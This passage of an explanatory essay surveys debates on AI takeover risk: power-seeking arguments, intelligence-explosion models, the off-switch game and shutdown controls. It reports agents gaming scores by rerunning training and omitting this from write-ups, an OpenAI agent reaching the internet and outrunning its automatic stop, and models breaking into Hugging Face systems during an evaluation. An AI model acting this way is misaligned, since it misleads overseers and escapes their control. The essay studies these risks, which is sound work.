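Tarsney adds that one agent can have more power without another having less. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney doesn't defend the claim that future AI will have random goals, and he is unsure how much weight the argument deserves. But he notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry. This is a good answer to Gallow's warning about "more likely" and "likely", because a danger to everyone can matter even if its probability is well below 50%.

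### The other things an AI might care about

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes up Gallow's distinction between what is useful to an agent and what the agent will pursue. Agents usually have several goals, and they won't always pursue one at the expense of all the rest. Proponents must therefore show that an AI would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power, not just that power would help it with many of its goals.

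Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take the danger seriously, but they accept that an agent can seek power without destroying all its competitors. They note that a state seeking power may spare some of its rivals because it cares at least modestly about the welfare of people in other states.

This objection is strong if an AI cares about people at all, but it fails for an AI that is indifferent to them, because such an AI gives up nothing it values when people lose control. The objection therefore depends on whether training reliably produces some concern for people, and whether that concern is strong enough to outweigh the AI's other goals when they conflict.

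Bales and colleagues make a related complaint about both sides. As Goertzel observed, the goals that matter are the ones future systems turn out to have. Engineers and training data will shape those goals, so they are unlikely to be a random sample of all possible goals. Power might be useful for most possible goals but useless for the ones AI systems end up with, or it might be useful for those and useless for most others. Bales and colleagues criticize Gallow for assuming random desires, and the same criticism applies to Tarsney's model.

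They also point out that an AI could have some of the supposed instrumental goals without having the others. The legal scholar Peter Salib, for example, argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it couldn't control the goals of its successor. If so, an AI trying to preserve its goals would slow down an intelligence explosion. On the other hand, people might deliberately give an AI the goal of gaining power, and then we could predict that it would seek power without a theory of instrumental convergence.

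Another shared assumption is that the AI will consistently maximize expected utility. Some proponents argue that advanced systems must come to do so because others could exploit them if they didn't. Bales and colleagues cite philosophers who find the link between avoiding exploitation and maximizing utility less direct. They also cite the engineer Eric Drexler, who thinks people can build very capable AI that has no goals in the sense the argument assumes. But they note that companies have a reason to build systems with goals, because such systems are good at complicated tasks.

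### Multiplying the survival stories

Häggström puts the existential risk from AI over the next 100 years at around 10%, for reasons he gives in a separate book. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne show how to estimate the risk by treating their four survival stories as layers of protection, all of which must fail for humanity to be destroyed.

They give reasons to doubt each story. Scientific barriers may not stop AI progress in time, since even systems of roughly human ability could be dangerous. A worldwide ban is hard to agree on, because each country and company gains by continuing while everyone shares the risk. It is hard to keep AI systems' goals compatible with people's if the two compete for resources, or if people try to control systems that resist control. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. With a 0.1% chance of failure each year, the chance of at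 least one failure in 1,000 years would be about 63%.

Work toward one story can also make another less likely. A serious accident might frighten the world into a ban, so safety technology that prevents the accident could also prevent the ban. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a case in which a safety system saves a small city from an AI. Nobody then stops the research, and a later AI defeats the safety system and destroys humanity. They want researchers to plan how to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

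To estimate the overall risk, they assign each story a probability of success on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. The condition matters most for oversight, which has to work against AI systems whose goals are already known to be incompatible with ours. One of their imaginary forecasters, the "alignment fan", gives a 10% chance that the science proves too hard, 20% to a ban, 50% to compatible goals and 40% to oversight. The stories therefore fail with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, and the risk is

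0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 21.6%.

Other forecasters get very different answers:

| Forecaster | Science too hard | Ban | Compatible goals | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan (hopes for a ban) | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
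| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

All these numbers are illustrative, and the method can't establish which row is correct. They also cover the next few thousand years, so they aren't comparable with Christiano's estimate for the next three years. But a skeptic who uses the method does have to say which survival story they believe and how confident they are in it.

It also shows roughly how much the philosophers' objections could lower the estimated risk. Müller and Cannon, Gallow and the 2026 paper all give reasons to think that an AI's goals are more likely to be compatible with ours, or at least not to lead to a takeover. If they persuaded the alignment fan to raise the probability of compatible goals from 50% to 80%, the overall risk would fall from 21.6% to 8.6%, a large reduction that still leaves a serious danger. To get the risk below 1% without changing the other figures,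 the alignment fan would have to be about 98% sure that the AI's goals would be compatible with ours.

None of these papers supports that much confidence. Müller and Cannon allow that the standard argument may be sound, and Gallow says that the true part of instrumental convergence may be a reason to worry. He thinks the way to learn more is careful empirical work on what desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have.

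## Whether AI could improve itself ever faster

Tarsney's theorems predict most about an AI that could win overwhelming power, so the danger depends partly on how far and how quickly AI surpasses people. It would do so fastest through the intelligence explosion of step 2, which Chollet had given informal reasons to doubt. The philosopher David Thorstad argued against it in more detail, and economists have tried to measure the quantities that determine whether AI could improve itself ever faster.

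Thorstad (2022), in the working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, called the growth that an intelligence explosion requires "scientifically implausible". The version published in *Philosophical Studies* (Thorstad 2024) calls it "undersupported" instead. The milder word fits his argument better, because he argues that proponents need strong evidence for an explosion and haven't supplied any, not that an explosion is impossible.

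### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

According to the singularity hypothesis, AI systems will raise their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate until humanity's future depends on them. Chalmers had in mind a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Thorstad accepts that AI may approach human intelligence but doubts only the growth that is supposed to follow.

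Ordinary exponential growth would be too slow for an explosion. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Most proponents expect hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve approaches infinity at a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

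Thorstad's first reason for doubting that AI could improve itself ever faster is that such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence. Rapid growth often levels off. In a 1960 model, world population followed a hyperbola and reached infinity by 2026, but the actual population is about eight billion.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, from 1971 to 2014, but by the end this took 18 times as much research effort as at the start. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter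 who makes them.

Bottlenecks could also limit how fast AI improves itself. If engineers can't speed up the part of a program that takes a tenth of its running time, the whole program can run at most ten times faster, however much they speed up the rest. Better hardware requires mining, factories and power stations, and one slow step could delay everything else.

His fourth reason is that chipmaking faces physical limits. Chips overheat, new plants cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom. But Ho and colleagues estimated that ordinary chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100. These limits are therefore a better reason to expect delays than to expect AI to stop near the human level.

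Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Researchers who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Dettmers later made a similar argument about the resources needed for progress in AI.

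This argument depends on the choice of scale. In chess and Go, every 400 points of Elo rating multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so when a rating rises in a straight line, the odds of winning grow exponentially. Thorstad invited proponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and they now have one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) cites METR's finding that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. But developers also used exponentially more computing power over the same period, so the trend is not yet evidence that AI can accelerate its own progress.

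### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers argued that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, and gave Alan Turing as an example. He thought Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were available. Nobody denies that progress can be fast at that stage. The example also treats intelligence and design skill as the same thing, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. If we judge design skill by results, the gap between Turing and an average person was not small. These objections seem decisive against the example, though Chalmers's principle might be true for other reasons.

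Bostrom's argument is more elaborate. He writes the speed of progress as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. An intelligence explosion requires a lot of optimization power while recalcitrance stays low.

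Bostrom describes several ways that making machines more intelligent might stay easy. Engineers could quickly simplify a software copy of a human brain, or give an AI more to read or more hardware. Thorstad finds all this plausible, but sees no reason to think such gains would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that AI might be a single software insight away from superintelligence, or might suddenly improve once its general reasoning is good enough for it to work on itself. Thorstad says that without evidence, these suggestions only restate the hope behind the hypothesis.

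Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that an AI of intelligence I supplies design effort in proportion to I, while recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI further, falls as 1/I. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to I² and becomes infinite in finite time. He based the falling recalcitrance on Moore's law and software advances, supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad is right that the effort was far from constant, since chip research had to grow 18-fold. This removes Bostrom's evidence that progress gets easier as AI improves.

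### Harder ideas, but more researchers

However, an explosion could happen even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. In Thorstad's own example, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings in transistors. If the chips had been doing the research, and better designs hadn't needed new factories, progress would have sped up.

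Models of AI progress usually apply this reasoning to software and hold the hardware fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that developers can use improved software almost immediately, but new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. Software efficiency is how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power. Let r be the number of times this efficiency doubles when the total amount of research so far doubles.

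Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Once total research has doubled, the same computers can do 2^r times as much research each month. The next doubling needs twice as much new research as the last one did, so it takes

2 / 2^r = 2^(1−r)

times as long. At r = 1.2 this is 0.87, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.7 it is 1.23, so progress slows down. If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these figures:

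| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling of total research | 14.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months | 6 months |
| Third doubling | 18.2 months | 12 months | 9.1 months | 3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6.5 years | 12 months | 3.4 months | 17 hours |
| Time for all ten | 30 years | 10 years | 5.8 years | 2 years |
| Gain in software efficiency | 128 times | 1,024 times | 4,096 times | 1 million times |

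In every column, ideas get harder to find. At r = 1.2, growth is explosive in the mathematical sense, but ten doublings take almost six years, so people would have some time to notice and respond. An explosion within weeks needs a much higher r or a much faster start. An r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress, because a large AI workforce might make the first few doublings very short.

The model also can't hold indefinitely. At r = 1.2, each doubling is so much shorter than the last that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Few people in the field, if any, expect this to happen. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, one thing that would prevent it is the time it takes to use one AI to produce a better one. If developers always need at least a month to train and test the next system, the number of doublings in any period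 stays finite, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be extremely fast, but it would probably stop accelerating once nobody could shorten that cycle any further.

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, estimates r by comparing two growth rates. AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed level of performance, while staff numbers at leading labs have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithms of these rates, 0.92 and 0.86, gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The earlier estimates he collects have central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also calls the evidence mixed, but says the returns could plausibly be high enough for hyperbolic growth.

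Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must learn quickly enough to do the research tasks it can't do at first. In his model, those tasks otherwise limit overall progress, because more efficient AI helps only with tasks that AI can do. Tadepalli finds it absurd that, in the usual models, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

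He estimates the speed of this learning from METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete. By his calculation, each time that length doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. On that basis, capability is improving more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. This estimate is less certain than the estimate of r because it treats a task's length as a measure of how hard it is for AI. A model that can program for days may still be unable to choose a good research question, even if that takes a person only a minute.

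When Tadepalli drew his model's uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data come from the past and are too noisy. Better measurements of efficiency would help most, since knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion.

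### Whether computing power would hold back AI researchers

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, not what they need for their experiments. If experiments are the real constraint, his 49% is too high.

Economists study this kind of constraint with a production function, a formula for how much a given mix of inputs can produce. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the amount of research labor, whether from people or AI. If both have equal weight, a standard formula for research output is

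F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The number σ, called the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0.5 they substitute poorly, and the formula simplifies to

F = 2KL / (K + L).

One unit each of researchers and computers gives an output of 1. With ten times as many researchers on the same computers, output rises to 1.82. With a million times as many, it is just under 2, and no number of researchers can raise it above that. They would have plenty of ideas but would spend nearly all their time waiting for computers to test them.

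The ceiling rises steeply with σ. With equal weights, it is 2 at σ = 0.5, 16 at σ = 0.8 and 512 at σ = 0.9, and there is no ceiling at 1 or above. A skeptic therefore has to show that extra thinking is a poor substitute for computers, not just that research needs them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to price changes between 2014 and 2024. If computing power becomes cheaper relative to staff and a lab responds by shifting strongly toward it, the two must be good substitutes.

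They got two opposite answers from the same data. When they measured K as raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58, which leaves no ceiling. When they instead counted how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

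The reason is that the two measures imply opposite price trends. A unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace staff. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near that size rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that staff were not a good substitute for them.

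Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct data on how much computing power labs used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the labs used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they admit, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is also doubtful, because if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed completely. In one of their checks, calculating computing prices differently also lowered the first estimate to 0.89. At that value there is a ceiling again, though with equal weights it would be roughly 300 times the starting output.

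The dispute is over how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Fixed hardware would be much less of an obstacle if a brilliant AI could predict the result of a large experiment from a thousand small ones. But if some ideas work only at full size, the AI would have to wait for hardware to become available to test them. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an intelligence explosion with σ below 1 would require discoveries to become easier as software improves, which they find fairly implausible.

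### A weaker hypothesis

Some defenders of the singularity hypothesis have responded by making weaker claims. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but its author still finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do by enough to matter for safety. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought and a coauthor similarly argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying as the strong one and much easier to defend.

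In the podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, recorded in October 2025, Thorstad complained that people retreat to weaker versions of their claim when challenged. That would be a fair criticism of anyone who defends a weaker version but still draws conclusions that require the stronger one. But the weaker version could still be true, whatever its defenders used to believe.

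In Bostrom's scenario, one project gains so much power within days or months that no rival can stop it. Thorstad argues that if AI improves more slowly, rivals have time to catch up and people have time to react. An AI without overwhelming abilities would have to rely on things like hacking, money and influence, and he says nobody has shown in enough detail how these could destroy humanity. He adds that a distant danger gives us less reason to act now, because today's safety work may not apply to future systems.

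The point about distance is much weaker now that AI solves famous problems in mathematics. The other two points are still good, but they apply only to someone who has given up the idea of rapid growth altogether. At r = 1.2, software in the simple model becomes 4,096 times as efficient in under six years, and most of the ten doublings after the first take less than eight months. A half-year lead would give a lab a larger and larger advantage as the doublings got shorter.

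Readers of Davidson's paper also objected that his model treats doubling the number of copies of an AI as equal to doubling the number of researchers, even though the copies would share the same ideas and blind spots. Davidson's coauthor replied that if a lab could duplicate one talented researcher, her copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, while a lab that hired more people would have to settle for less and less talented ones. One critic answered that a few copies might work well, but a company staffed entirely by them would suffer from groupthink.

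Both points seem right, and with r so close to 1, the balance between them matters. Suppose copies duplicate one another's work so much that doubling their number is worth only 0.9 of a doubling in human researchers. Tadepalli's estimate of r then falls from 1.07 to 0.96, and progress slows instead of speeding up.

### AI agents as AI researchers in 2026

All these models assume that AI can do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. For each behavior, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to fix a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw the model's score and tried again, for up to two days.

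The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The experimenters also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

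The contest favored the agents because they could keep revising their methods, unlike the people, and because their result for each failure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. They also caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of runs, for example by agents that resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a lab could afford to let agents make many attempts.

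AI models did much worse in a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch then compared their results with a technique that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

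Measured generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and correcting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up omitted the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

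The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, but neither matched its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the paper's method without attribution. Apparently the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, although they say recent models do much better than models from a year earlier would have.

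The starting points probably explain part of the difference between the two experiments, as Thorstad's fishing analogy would predict. Chen's agents worked on small models with plenty of room for improvement, while Epoch's had to beat a strong method that people had already refined. Chen's agents also got an answer every half hour from a single chip, so a shortage of computing power hardly affected them. Someone who expects an explosion has to believe that research on the largest models will become more like Chen's experiment.

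Open-ended research is harder still, because the agent has no score to show whether it has succeeded. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which draws on two case studies, objects that most tests of automated research cover narrow tasks with results that are easy to check, unlike much of AI research.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in a post for Epoch AI that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve that data. Some researchers have now taken this advice. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times from the newer model alone. Like Chen's task, this one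 had a clear score, and a person was still in charge of the work.

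## Dependence on people and machinery: the off switch and the difficulty of building things

Some skeptics argue that people could always turn off a dangerous AI because, however quickly it improved, it would still run on machines that people own, power and repair. Others argue that intelligence alone does not get physical things built. Both versions of this hardware-layer objection are reasons to reject step 5, the claim that AI could win power in the physical world.

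### Turing's remark about the power

In his BBC radio talk "Can Digital Computers Think?" on May 15, 1951, Turing said that people should feel humbled even if they could control thinking machines by turning off the power. Gonçalves (2023) quotes the passage in full in *Irony with a Point*. Turing compared the humiliation to being overtaken in intelligence by pigs or rats. He called the danger from machines "remote but not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

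In another talk from about the same time, Turing expected machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" soon after they began to think, and eventually "to take control". Gonçalves reads both talks as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who feared for their position, but argues that Turing really believed such machines were possible. Turing granted for the sake of argument that an off switch might work but never tried to show that it would, so he is a poor authority for the view that it removes the risk.

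### When a machine would leave its switch alone

Some people argue that an AI would have no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programmed it to value survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answers that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so even a robot that cares only about coffee has a reason to stay on. Russell and three colleagues then looked for a kind of robot that would have a reason to let people switch it off. Their paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), describes a robot that wants to do what is good for a particular person but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once without consulting her, it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or it can switch itself off, which is assigned a value of zero.

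Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

If it waits, and she knows which case is the real one, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one. The expected value is then

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone, because it learns something from the human's decision. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 learns nothing from her decision. It gets 10 whether it waits or not, and if she might stop a good action by mistake, it does better to bypass her.

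In the next table, the stakes stay the same and only the robot's confidence changes. The last column shows how often she could choose wrongly, in either direction, before the robot would do better not to ask her.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
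| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Above the limit in the first row, the robot would switch itself off. In the other rows it would go ahead without her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic person, who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

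Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here, s measures how strongly her willingness to allow the action rises with its true value, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if lightning operated the switch instead of a person. Their example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler's choices have little to do with whether the car is driving well, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

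Engineers can't solve the problem by making a robot completely unsure of what people want, because the robot would then be useless to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes their result as a fine balance between too much certainty and too little.

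The mathematics is sound, but the model assumes that the robot already wants what is good for the person, which is much of what proponents doubt in step 3. A robot that cared only about paper clips would learn nothing about paper clips from her veto. The robot may also become less uncertain over time. An AI that had studied people for years might be very sure what they wanted and equally sure that they often make mistakes, which would put it near the bottom of the table. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that even a robot that knew her preferences exactly might lack some fact that she has, and could do something she knew would be disastrous. They also note that in their model, her decision is the robot's only source of information about its goal. With other sources, it would have less reason to wait for her.

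### How fast a company can stop its own AI

A skeptic can reply that an AI's goals don't matter as long as people control the equipment it runs on. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Utilities supply the electricity, and technicians replace the parts that fail. If chip deliveries stopped, AI could not grow for long, but the chips already installed would keep running. Cutting the power to a data center would stop them, but it would also stop everything else in the building, so a company that wants to stop an AI normally uses software to end the job.

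Shutting down an AI system doesn't always go as planned. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would halt a flagged process if staff could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet, which it was not supposed to do, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. As Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The job should have stopped automatically at that point but didn't. It ran for roughly two and a half hours after the alert before employees shut it down manually.

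After this failure, the company built a central system for stopping research jobs, which it describes in OpenAI's *Control Room*. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, explains that the software running the model checks whether a job still has permission each time the job needs more output, and refuses the request once someone has marked the job as stopped. The delay arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If the central system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests. The system covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, while models that serve the public have separate means of shutdown.

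The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring program triggers the stop. In September, 12 minutes passed before any alert, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay. OpenAI has dealt with part of the remaining delay by automating the decision in some cases. On November 18, it published an overview of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026). According to a report on the overview by the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

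Skeptics can fairly count this episode in their favor. People noticed the problem the same day and ended the job, and OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 to look for the cause. But the automatic stop failed. The agent had also been working on a search exercise, so stopping it was a milder test of an off switch than stopping a system with a strong reason to keep running.

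### Why people might leave it on

Proponents doubt that people would use an off switch in time, though most don't claim that one is physically impossible. Somebody has to notice the problem first, and a sign such as a failing service is easy to mistake for an ordinary fault. In July 2026, several OpenAI models got past their controls during a security evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI began treating this as a security incident on July 5, the day after an internal service that the models had misused became unstable and stopped working.

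People also have to agree on who can order a shutdown. After the July break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order that a dangerous AI system be slowed down or shut down. Senator John Kennedy proposed leaving that power with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked his bill in September. That month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state officials to advance their own kill switch and to check regularly that it works. All this happened when nobody was under pressure. In an emergency, officials might also disagree about whether the AI was dangerous at all, and in Christiano's scenario the AI would encourage that confusion.

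The last difficulty is that people may not want to stop a system they rely on. People own every machine in the banking system and could turn it off tomorrow, but nobody would do so on a mere suspicion. If hospitals, utilities and armies came to depend on AI similarly, a shutdown would do immediate and certain harm, while the danger from the AI might seem speculative. OpenAI's staff already use unreleased models for everyday work, and these models have access to the company's internal messages and source code. Stan adds that large models run in data centers around the world, set up so that no single failure stops them, and that a company may not control all of these sites.

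The argument that AI depends on people and machinery is strong for today's systems, which companies can and do shut down. It becomes weaker as people hand more work to AI, though they can choose how much to hand over. A skeptic who trusts the off switch therefore has good reason to support testing it regularly and making sure hospitals and power grids can run for a while without AI.

### Two hardware failures at Oxide

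Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer who co-founded the computer company Oxide, gave the best-known statement of the engineering version of this argument in a developer conference talk, *Intelligence is not Enough* (Cantrill, 2023). He was responding to a post claiming that nobody had offered a substantial counterargument to fears of extinction. He observed that people who explain how AI would kill everyone usually have it design a new weapon, such as a pathogen or microscopic machines. He argued that engineering takes more than intelligence, using stories from Oxide, which had spent four years designing a new kind of server, a task he considered much easier than making a bioweapon.

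In the first story, the processor on Oxide's new circuit board would not start. When the engineers switched it on, it did nothing for 1.25 seconds, then reset itself and began again. They suspected the power supply, but their measurements looked very good. They improved it further, and the processor still reset. A testing tool from AMD, the processor's maker, also showed that the power was fine. The engineers began connecting pins that were supposed to stay unconnected, soldering on tiny wires by hand, but nothing changed. This went on for weeks, and without a working processor Oxide had no product.

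The fault was in the voltage regulator, which supplies the processor with power. When the processor starts, it requests a particular voltage from the regulator. The regulator supplied the right voltage but never sent the message confirming this, so the processor waited 1.25 seconds and then timed out. Everyone had been measuring the power, which was fine. The error was in the regulator's built-in software, one of the few such programs in the machine that Oxide had not written.

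The second story is about a network card that worked only some of the time. A card like this exchanges data with the processor over several parallel connections, which the two have to set up together at startup. Sometimes all the connections formed, sometimes only a few did, and sometimes they ran at the wrong speed. The engineers recorded each stage of the setup and eventually found that the card had to be reset twice to work reliably.

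Nobody had noticed this because ordinary computers start with a program called the BIOS, which had been resetting such cards twice for several generations of machines. Cantrill thinks somebody probably added the second reset for a device from the 1980s or 1990s. Oxide's computer had no BIOS, so its cards were reset only once. The manufacturer confirmed that its cards had behaved this way for 19 years.

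### What Cantrill concluded from them

Cantrill says intelligence did not solve these problems because the documentation was incorrect and the solution should not have worked, according to everything the engineers had read. He said a superintelligent being would not have suggested it. He credits the team's resilience, rigor, optimism and teamwork, because people had to keep trying and encourage one another after weeks without progress.

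Cantrill credits curiosity for another discovery. Oxide's machines were corrupting data, apparently at random. Someone with less expertise than the others noticed that the affected memory addresses were all similar, which led the team to a processor feature that didn't behave as they expected. Cantrill calls these qualities human and says that programs have no willpower or drive. He thinks AI can help engineers, but "it cannot engineer autonomously".

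He also quoted his daughter, who likes to point out that AI has no arms or legs. He thinks this is deeper than it sounds, because an AI that wanted to kill everyone would need the means to produce weapons while people fought back as hard as they could.

The Oxide stories are good evidence that nobody can work out how a real machine will behave from its documentation alone. Somebody had to discover the regulator's missing message and the card's second reset by measurement. The stories are weaker evidence that a program could not have made those discoveries. A program doesn't need willpower to try a five-hundredth experiment, and proponents would count noticing a pattern in a list of addresses, or choosing the next thing to measure, as part of intelligence. A superintelligence would by definition have most of the skills of a good debugger, which Cantrill contrasts with intelligence.

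A small company found both faults within weeks, so the stories show that building things is slow but not impossible.

### Experiments take time

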